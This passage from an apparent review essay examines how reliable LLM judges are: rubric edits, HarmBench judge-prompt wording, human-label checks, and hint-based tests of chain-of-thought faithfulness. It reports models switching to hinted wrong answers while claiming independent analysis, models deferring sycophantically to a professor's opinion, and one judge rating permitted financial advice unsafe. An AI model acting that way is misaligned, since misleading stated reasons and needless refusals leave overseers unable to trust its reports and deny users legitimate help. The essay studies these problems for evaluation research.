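The strict rubric can change which response should win. A detailed answer with one factual error might be better overall than a vague answer without errors, but it loses under the strict rubric. If both responses contain an error, the strict rubric does not determine a winner. The evidence-first rubric keeps the standard criterion and changes only the procedure, so a judge should reach the same verdict as under the standard rubric.

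The rubrics should agree when the error determines which response is better. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an eight-character password. One response gives a password with ten characters and the other gives one with eight, so the second should win under all three rubrics.

Ba and colleagues do not report accuracy for each rubric separately, so their results cannot show which one works best. Instead, they combine changes in the judges' preferences under the different rubrics with changes when the two responses swap places. The result is one of three warning signs for each pair of responses. The others are how divided or unsure the judges are, and how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' behaviour would predict. Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the overall risk score is:

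risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

where u is uncertainty, c is the mismatch in confidence and s is sensitivity to the changed conditions. In one case, four of the five judges chose the wrong response. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gives a risk of 0.955, so the method would have sent the case to a person despite the judges' agreement.

On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, the majority of judges chose the wrong response in 37% of all cases, but in only 24% of cases in the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMEval², a set of human preferences, the figures were 21% and 16%. These estimates are rough because the test sets had only 83 and 40 items. Many errors also remained among the low-risk verdicts. If all the judges prefer the wrong response under every rubric, comparing rubrics will not reveal the error.

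### Whether agreement shows that judges follow the rubric

Judges agreed much more closely in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered all the questions and then graded all the answers three times. The judges had the official answer and detailed scoring criteria where the exam boards had published them.

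Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Luna's answers scored up to 14.3 percentage points higher when Luna used more reasoning effort, but increasing a judge's reasoning effort changed the scores it gave by at most 0.6 points. Six configurations of two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper judges.

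To find out why, Lin removed parts of the scoring material for 12 of the questions and had the six cheaper judges grade the same answers again. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

| Material given to the judge | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and point levels | 0.880 | – |
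| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points |

Removing the criteria and point levels made almost no difference. Agreement fell and scores rose substantially only when Lin also removed the official answer. The title's claim that grading needs a rubric holds only because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. Without the official answer, the judges could still tell good answers from bad on a maths question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions where they needed it, the spread of scores across answers shrank to about a third of its previous size.

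Lin's judges agreed just as well after the criteria were removed, so agreement among judges does not show that they follow the criteria. A better test is to change a criterion and see whether the right scores change. Lin did not reverse or replace any criteria, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges would have followed a new one.

Low agreement statistics can also be misleading. On six questions for which the exam boards had published no scoring criteria, the intraclass correlation was 0.466. The judges disagreed by about 8 percentage points per answer, slightly less than on the questions with detailed rubrics. The correlation was low because they gave all the answers similar marks, so even small disagreements were large relative to the differences between answers. Kappa can also be low despite close agreement when most verdicts are the same.

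Lin did not have human examiners grade the answers. As a check, the judges graded blank answers, which always received zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. This shows that the judges could recognise blank and fully correct answers, but not that they marked partly correct answers as an examiner would. On essays, the average marks for the six sets of answers fell within 4 percentage points of each other, whatever material the judges had. Lin notes that only human graders could show whether the essays were really that similar.

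One study suggests that judges of different sizes can perform similarly without matching human graders well. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had four older models grade student essays directly from a rubric, then measured agreement with human scores using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Agreement was 0.44 for GPT-4o, 0.46 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-70B, but only 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B. Size therefore did matter at the lower end, and the judge in the reversed-criterion experiment is also a small model.

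Hong and colleagues then turned the rubric into a fixed checklist, required the judge to cite evidence from the essay, and used 200 human-scored examples to adjust the results to the human scale. GPT-4o-mini's agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.71. Adjusting its direct scores in the same way, without the checklist or the evidence, raised agreement only to 0.54. The fixed checklist itself made little measurable difference. When the judge interpreted the original rubric each time instead, agreement was 0.68, within the margin of error of the full method.

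Even a judge that follows a rubric exactly can produce a misleading score if the rubric is faulty. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. A panel of five expert profiles simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, so the figure reflects a model's opinion. If that opinion is right, a response graded with one of these 10 rubrics could fail the most important requirement and still score well.

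If evaluators have kept the judge's verdict on each criterion, they can correct the weights without having the judge grade anything again. The correction can still change how accurate the total is. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time about whether a report has the required headings and 70% of the time about whether its diagnosis is sound. If headings carry 80% of the weight and the diagnosis 20%, the judge misgrades 10% of the available points on average. If the evaluators reverse those weights, that share rises to 25%, even though the verdicts are the same.

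## Rewording the judge's instructions in a harmful-response benchmark

The rubric edits that Ding and colleagues tested changed how much weight the judge gave to different considerations, and validation did not detect the effects. Zhang (2026) found in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that smaller edits, which change only the words around the definition, can more than double the share of a model's responses that a judge calls harmful, even though such edits should not change any verdict.

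Zhang used *HarmBench*, a benchmark that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built to measure how readily models comply with harmful requests. It contains 510 requests, 400 of them text-only, on topics such as cybercrime, weapons, misinformation and copyright. A grader labels each response as harmful or not, and the main result is the share labelled harmful.

Mazeika and colleagues count a response as harmful if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to. Malicious code counts even if it does not work, because they wanted to measure willingness rather than skill. They trained a Llama 2 model to grade most responses. For the 100 copyright requests, a program checks whether the response contains the protected text.

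Zhang replaced both graders with a general-purpose judge and changed the criterion to count a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. Code that does not work might not count as harmful under this definition, so Zhang's rates are not comparable with official HarmBench scores.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

Six models each answered the 400 text requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under twelve prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Half of the prompts call for a claim-by-claim assessment of the response, and half call for a single overall assessment. Separately, half give the judge a role, such as a senior safety evaluator, while the others only describe the task. That makes four combinations, or cells, and Zhang wrote three wordings for each. The paper reports 28,812 judgments, and Zhang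 excluded the 4.6% that were unreadable.

The table shows the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful.

| Prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, with a role | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no role | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall, with a role | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall, no role | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

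The rates range from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of about 97 responses out of 400. Rewording alone changed the rate by 20 percentage points in the top row.

DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing of the six target models and GPT-4.1 the smallest, at 2.1 points. The average swing across all twelve prompts was 13.4 points. Within a cell, rewording moved the rate by an average of 10.8 points when using the cell with the largest swing for each model, and by about 8.7 points when averaging over all four cells.

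Wording still affected the harmful rate more than the two differences Zhang designed the experiment to test. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 13.6% with the overall prompts and 10.7% with the claim-by-claim prompts. It was 12.9% without a role and 11.4% with one. The third wordings averaged 17.0%, about twice the 8.4% of the second wordings.

Zhang suggests that role descriptions such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter. But for five of the six models, the third wording also gave the highest rate in the cells without a role. In one of those cells, the second prompt begins "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and the third "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content". The paper's appendix reproduces only these opening instructions and summarises the message that follows, so differences in that message could also have affected the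 rates.

Some of the changes could be random, since Zhang ran each prompt only once. Weng and colleagues measured this noise by giving safety judges identical prompts repeatedly. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed in 6.8% of comparisons between runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 0.7%. At the higher rate, about 27 of 400 verdicts would change, but in both directions, so the harmful rate would typically move by only about one percentage point. Noise could explain GPT-4.1's swing but not DeepSeek V3's.

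Weng and colleagues also had three people confirm that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning, which Zhang does not report doing. The rewrite that changed the most verdicts for two of their judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, only moved the policy's exceptions to the front. It changed 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, beyond the noise. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest judge they tested, showed no such effect, so the strongest judges may be less sensitive to rewording than Zhang's results suggest.

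### Copyright requests account for most of the change

The effect of rewording depended heavily on the type of request:

| Type of request | Number of requests | Average harmful rate | Swing across prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
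| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The 39.6-point swing on copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the total, moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. The overall rate for the six models combined varied by 11.9 points, from 5.7% to 17.6%, so copyright accounts for roughly four-fifths of the change. On the other 300 requests, rewording could have moved the combined rate by about 3.5 points at most. These estimates are rough because Zhang's category figures imply an average harmful rate of 9.4%, while the main results average 12.2%.

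Zhang's definition of harm does not fit copyright requests well. A model that reproduces song lyrics has done what the user asked, but lyrics are not actionable information in the usual sense, so the definition leaves unclear whether they count. Zhang mentions paraphrases of protected text as another contested case. Neither verdict is clearly wrong in such cases, and a small change in the judge's instructions may be enough to change the verdict. HarmBench's official program avoids the problem by checking for the protected text.

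The cybercrime results are better evidence that a judge can be stable. The judge called 15% of those responses harmful, and the rate changed by only 3.5 points. The harassment results show little, because the judge found no harmful responses under any of the prompts.

### Rankings within and between prompts

DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.89, so two prompts' rankings typically differed on about one of the fifteen pairs of models.

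The least stable pair was GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted a reversal whenever at least one of the twelve prompts gave GLM-5 the higher rate and at least one other gave it to Sonnet. This happened in 83.6% of the samples. In the original results, GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine prompts, the two tied under one, and Sonnet had the higher rate under two, by at most 1.8 points. The two models are too close for a single prompt to separate them reliably.

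Comparing scores from different prompts is much riskier. DeepSeek V3's lowest harmful rate was 13.3%, while Sonnet's highest was 21.9%. If one team tested DeepSeek V3 with the prompt that gave its lowest rate, and another tested Sonnet with the prompt that gave its highest, DeepSeek V3 would look safer, although it did worse than Sonnet under every prompt Zhang tried. A fixed limit, such as a maximum harmful rate of 20%, would have the same problem.

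### Changing the judge as well

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the same twelve prompts among three judges. This made individual verdicts less consistent than with Sonnet alone, lowering the average kappa between pairs of prompts from 0.62 to 0.47. Rankings also became less consistent, with the average Kendall's tau falling from 0.89 to 0.74. The average swing in harmful rates was 11.4 points, down from 13.4.

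Zhang reports that GLM-5 gave systematically higher rates than the other two judges. But GLM-5 received only the third wordings, which had also produced Sonnet's highest rates. The last column of the table below gives Sonnet's averages for the same prompts, calculated from the first experiment.

| Prompts | Judge in the second experiment | Its average harmful rate | Sonnet's average |
|---|---|---|---|
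| Claim by claim, first and second wordings | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall, first and second wordings | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All third wordings | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Sonnet, not stricter. The wording made it look strict.

### Checking harmful rates against human labels

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3, or whether both are wrong. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for a similar comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* They ran eight graders on the same 1,040 responses, which two older Llama models had given to adversarial versions of harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled every response and found 48 harmful.

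| Grader | Harmful rate | Harmful responses missed | Other responses flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.6% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.5% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 3.2% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
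| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.8% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scores from 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.5% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

A grader can report the right harmful rate while misjudging many individual responses, so a plausible rate doesn't show that a prompt is accurate. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5, its rate matched the human rate, but it missed a third of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged the same number of harmless ones. OpenAI Moderation's rate was only one percentage point too high, although it missed 35 of the 48.

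Such errors can also reverse a comparison. The human labels gave similar rates of harmful responses for the two Llama models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed fake news and other misinformation from Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7% because it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons.

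Evaluators can also change the harmful-response rate after the judge has finished scoring, by changing the cutoff. Wan and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it scored 3 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. Counting only scores of 5, as some published studies do, reduces the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

The human labels reflect one person's reading of one criterion, which required fake news to be plausible enough to cause harm but counted steps towards making a weapon as harmful even if they would not work. Other definitions of harm are reasonable, but researchers often do not give any. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing models for harmful behaviour and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

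### When only the writing style changes

A judge's verdict can also change when the instructions stay the same but the response is written differently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge* with 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. A language model rewrote each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story without changing the information. People labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

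Lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, and news reports had mixed effects. Stories caused the largest errors:

| Judge | False-negative rate, original → story | False-positive rate, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.06 |

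HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they read like stories. It also flagged fewer harmless responses in the story style, so that style made it more lenient overall. If 20% of a model's responses were harmful, these error rates would give a measured rate of about 35% for the original style and 24% for stories. A model that tends to answer in stories could look safer for that reason alone. With 50 responses in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

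### Different target models and types of harm

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report much worse accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected four target models' responses to 100 HarmBench requests under five adversarial settings and obtained 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four safety judges averaged under 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

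Accuracy also varied across combinations of target model and setting. When the models received the requests unmodified, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. A judge that passes validation on one model's responses may be less accurate on another's.

These figures do not measure a judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because Schwinn and colleagues saved labelling effort by labelling only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People found only 22% of these harmful. The selection left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy for judges to score. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and almost all of those were harmless. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 harmful responses, so a grader can be accurate overall but inaccurate on the cases that determine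 the harmful rate.

Judges also differ in which types of harm they recognise. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether GPT-4o-mini's responses were safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two judges. Alpha was 0.60 on requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, but −0.04, no better than chance, on requests for automated decisions and for advice in regulated fields such as finance.

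Much of that disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The other judges mostly rated it safe. Without human labels, Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not tell which judges were right, but the judges appear to have applied different criteria rather than misread the responses. The judges agreed much more closely on whether the model had refused a request about violence or crime, with an alpha of 0.90.

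Similar overall rates can hide such differences. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that draw on retrieved documents, found that three safety judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses. But one of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, and more about chemical weapons and explosives. Changing the mix of requests would therefore change which judge looked strictest.

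Using several judges would not always help, because Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently contradicted the human labels.

Repeated sampling makes false positives more damaging. Many adversarial evaluations collect several responses to each request and count a failure if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, the method that seemed most effective at producing harmful responses became the least effective once they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

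## Three definitions of a faithful chain of thought

All of Zhang's prompts used the same definition of harm, so when two of them produced opposite verdicts on a response, at least one was wrong. Graders can also disagree because they apply different definitions under the same name, in which case both may be right. This second kind of disagreement occurs in research on whether AI models describe their own reasoning accurately.

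Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They usually can't check that directly, so they test it with hints. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers infer that the hint influenced the answer. A grader then reads the reasoning and counts it as faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

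Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three graders on the same responses. Twelve open-weight models had answered 498 questions with each of five kinds of hint, and had switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of the 29,880 answers. The graders classified 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of those 10,276 responses as faithful.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The 74.4% comes from a program that searches the reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as "previous conversation" or a professor "suggesting" something. It counts reasoning with any match as faithful, so reasoning meets this definition if it mentions the hint.

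The 69.7% comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which applied a stricter criterion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the companion paper that produced the responses, reproduces its prompt. The prompt requires the hint to be "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning uses it as evidence or defers to it. Reasoning that mentions the hint only to dismiss it, question it or check it independently should be graded unfaithful.

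The 82.6% comes from a pipeline that combines the two criteria. It accepts every response that matches a pattern and sends the rest to three judges, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which decide by majority vote. The judges received the same prompt as Sonnet. The pipeline counts reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint in a recognised phrase or if the majority of judges find that it relied on the hint.

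Young gives an example in which a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The patterns accept this response because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet rejects it because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for choosing B. Each verdict is correct under that grader's criterion.

Which verdict is more useful depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to find out what outside information the model has seen can still learn about the professor from this text. But the model had chosen another answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false and would mislead anyone who wants to trust its stated reasons.

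### Why kappa is so low for one kind of hint

The table compares the pipeline's verdicts with Sonnet's for each kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Both faithful | Only the pipeline | Only Sonnet | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this answer (sycophancy) | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| The model chose this answer before (consistency) | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
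| Tags in the question contain this answer (metadata) | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| The grading system expects this answer (grader) | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer (unethical) | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 |

For the sycophancy hints, the pipeline accepted 1,978 of 2,034 responses, or 97.2%, and Sonnet accepted 1,097, or 53.9%. They agreed on 1,149, which is 56.5%. Two graders with these acceptance rates and unrelated verdicts would agree on

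0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537

of responses, so kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

The verdicts are closely related, although a kappa this close to zero suggests otherwise. Sonnet accepted only two of the 56 responses that the pipeline rejected. If the verdicts had been unrelated, it would have accepted about 30. Kappa is low because the pipeline accepted nearly twice as many responses as Sonnet. Even if Sonnet had accepted none of the responses that the pipeline rejected, kappa would have been only about 0.06.

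Two accurate graders should produce this pattern if one has a stricter criterion. Reasoning that openly relies on a hint must also mention it, so nearly everything that passes the strict test should also pass the lenient one.

The pipeline and Sonnet agreed most on grader hints, with a kappa of 0.42 and similar acceptance rates (80.6% for the pipeline and 77.7% for Sonnet). But they still disagreed on 543 of 2,829 responses (19%), in both directions. A stricter criterion would produce disagreements in only one direction, so grader hints provide stronger evidence of grader error than the kind of hint with the lowest kappa.

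### Disagreements that definitions cannot explain

Young concludes that the gap between the graders reflects different definitions, not measurement error. That conclusion fits the results for sycophancy hints well, but it is too strong for the results as a whole.

Across the five kinds of hint, Sonnet accepted 722 responses that the pipeline rejected, about a quarter of the 2,768 disagreements. The pipeline rejected a response only if the patterns found no mention of the hint and the panel found no reliance on it. The panel and Sonnet had the same instructions, so different definitions cannot explain these 722 cases. Sonnet accepted 40% of the responses that the panel had rejected.

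Some of these conflicts may arise because the judges received different excerpts. The panel received at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, while Sonnet received up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. In English, 4,000 characters is roughly 1,000 tokens, and the models' median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. The panel could easily have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

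Other conflicts look like mistakes. In one of Young's examples, a model wrote that answer D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". Sonnet took this as an implicit reference to the metadata hint and marked the chain of thought faithful. Young considers both verdicts defensible, but such a vague phrase hardly shows that the model relied on an answer key.

The other 2,046 disagreements are responses that only the pipeline accepted. Many reflect the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it, but some come from the panel and so are again conflicts under one prompt. Young's figures give two different estimates of how many come from the panel. The overall rate of 74.4% for the patterns implies that the panel added about 840 acceptances, but the rates for each kind of hint average about 82%, which implies about 70. On either estimate, the difference in definition accounts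 for at most three quarters of the disagreements.

### Rankings of the twelve models

The choice of grader also changed which models looked most faithful. The table shows six of the twelve models, with each one's rank among all twelve in brackets. The last column also uses Sonnet's verdicts but weights each kind of hint equally.

| Target model | Pipeline | Sonnet | Sonnet, hints weighted equally |
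|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) | 69.5% (3) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2) | 89.9% (1) | 74.6% (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4) | 74.8% (5) | 66.6% (4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% (5) | 84.9% (2) | 65.1% (5) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) | 72.6% (2) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) | 39.8% (12) |

Qwen3.5-27B fell from first to seventh largely because of the sycophancy cases, in which the hint was a professor's opinion. Its reasoning almost always mentioned the hints, but Sonnet classified it as relying on the professor's opinion in only 24.2% of these cases, the lowest rate of any model. OLMo-3.1-32B had the highest rate, 78.4%, and rose from ninth to third.

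The rank correlation between the pipeline and Sonnet was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two graders, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts.

Qwen3.5-27B's rise from seventh to third in the last column comes from the mix of cases, not the grader. The models followed different hints at different rates, so an average over all responses gives each model a different mix of easy and hard cases. To compare models, an evaluator has to hold both that mix and the definition constant.

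### The 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time, a figure that later work often quotes. Young's rates for DeepSeek-R1 are 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. The two studies differ in many other ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
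| Opinion hint | A brief opinion | Adds the professor's expertise and calls the answer well established |
| Unauthorised-access hint | Leaves it to the model whether to use the answer | Tells the model to use the answer |
| Grading hint | Computer code | Plain English |
| Hinted answers | Sometimes correct | Always wrong |
| Hint through marks on example answers | Included | Not used |
| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | An earlier one | The 0528 release |
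| Switches that would happen by chance | Corrected for | Not corrected for |
| Judge's prompt | Described but not published | Published |

Young's graders differ by 20 points on identical responses. The 36-point gap between 74.8% and 39% could come from any combination of the differences in the table.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reproduce the original experiment in 2026 and found evidence that the choice of judge mattered. It gave two judges the same prompt and the same DeepSeek-R1 responses. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, put the rate of faithful reasoning close to 39%, much lower than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did. But DeepSeek-R1 also followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported. The judge doesn't affect that rate, so the experiments must have differed in some other way too.

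### One definition with two judges, and two definitions with one judge

Redwood Research's prompt has judges decide separately whether the reasoning mentions the hint and whether it depends on the hint. In all three disagreements that Redwood published, both judges found that the reasoning mentioned the hint but differed on whether it depended on the hint.

One of these is a plain error. In answering a question about a patient who refuses insulin, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly favoured option C in its reasoning, then noticed the leaked grading code, which expected B, and answered B. Claude 3 Opus mistook the final answer for C and so decided that this hint had played no part.

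Another case is much harder to settle. On a contract-law question, DeepSeek-R1 worked through the legal rule that supports B, but also wrote that it should "align with" the answer in the question's metadata. The graders had to decide whether it would probably have reached B without that hint. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the legal argument would have led to B anyway, while Claude 3 Opus judged that DeepSeek-R1 had relied on the metadata. DeepSeek-R1's text contains evidence for both judgments.

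*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, kept OpenAI's o3 as the judge and changed the definition of faithfulness. METR gave models maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue.

The strict definition required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict definition because it credits a dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the whole calculation.

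Models were not reliably faithful under the strict definition, even with complicated clues, but under the relaxed one they were faithful more than 97% of the time when the clue was too hard to decipher confidently without written reasoning. The judge and the responses were the same, so most of this difference comes from the definition.

A definition also has to specify whether it covers the reasoning, the final answer, or both. Young searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords, and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

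Some findings hold under more than one definition, although the size of the effect varies. Redwood Research found that all thirty models it tested were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a correct one. The median difference was 34 points when faithfulness required the reasoning to mention and use the hint, and about 21 points when it required only a mention.

### What human labels could settle

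Young collected no human labels and says that labelling 10,276 responses was not feasible. A sample would have been enough to answer the main question. If people labelled 200 of the 883 sycophancy responses that only the pipeline accepted, they could estimate the share that Sonnet judged correctly to within about 7 percentage points.

The labellers would need to label each response twice, first for whether the reasoning mentions the hint and then for whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Comparing the patterns with the first set of labels and Sonnet with the second would show each grader's errors under its own criterion. Any difference between the two sets of labels would come from the definitions. If the labellers only marked each response "faithful" or "unfaithful", the grader that shared their definition would look more accurate.

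Researchers could not use human labels to decide which definition to use, because that depends on what the result is for. Human labels also could not show whether a hint caused a particular answer, because people would be reading the same text as the judges. Only further runs of the model can help with that. Young treated every switch to the hinted option as influenced by the hint, but models sometimes change their answers at random. If they did so on 10% of questions and chose evenly among the other three options, about 3% of the answers given with a hint would switch to the hinted option by chance. That is nearly a tenth of the switches Young counted, and reasoning that never mentions the hint would be accurate in those cases.

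Zaman and Srivastava (2025) annotated responses for a similar test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and found that their judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with their annotations 80% of the time. The judge called at least 80% of responses unfaithful in every setting. If the annotators and the judge each called 80% of the annotated sample unfaithful, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.38.

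METR's researchers read every response that the relaxed judge had marked unfaithful, except those with the easiest clues. For clues that models could not use without written reasoning, they confirmed unfaithful reasoning in an average of 0.016% of runs. This review could correct the judge's false positives, but it could not find unfaithful reasoning that the judge had missed.

Zaman and Srivastava also object to the hint test. They argue that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer. They took responses that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the model's answer then changed, they counted the original reasoning as faithful, because it had affected the answer. With the professor hint, about 20% to 40% of one small model's failed responses counted as faithful,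 though the rate was usually below 20% for the other two models.

This test measures a different property from the hint test. A model could write a persuasive argument for the hinted answer and rely on that argument without mentioning the professor whose hint prompted it. The reasoning would then affect the answer but omit the influence that a monitor was looking for.

Their other evidence comes from sampling several responses to each question. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint rose to almost 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. But more samples raise this chance even when mentions are rare. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but a person who read only one would still see no mention of it 87% of the time.

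## From passing tests to code a maintainer would merge

"Solved" also has more than one meaning in programming benchmarks. It can mean that a model's code passes a set of tests, or that the software project's maintainers would accept it. Many evaluations use tests because they take few resources to run, but maintainers would not accept much of the code that passes them.

### How tests grade a patch

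SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The target model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a proposed set of changes to the code.

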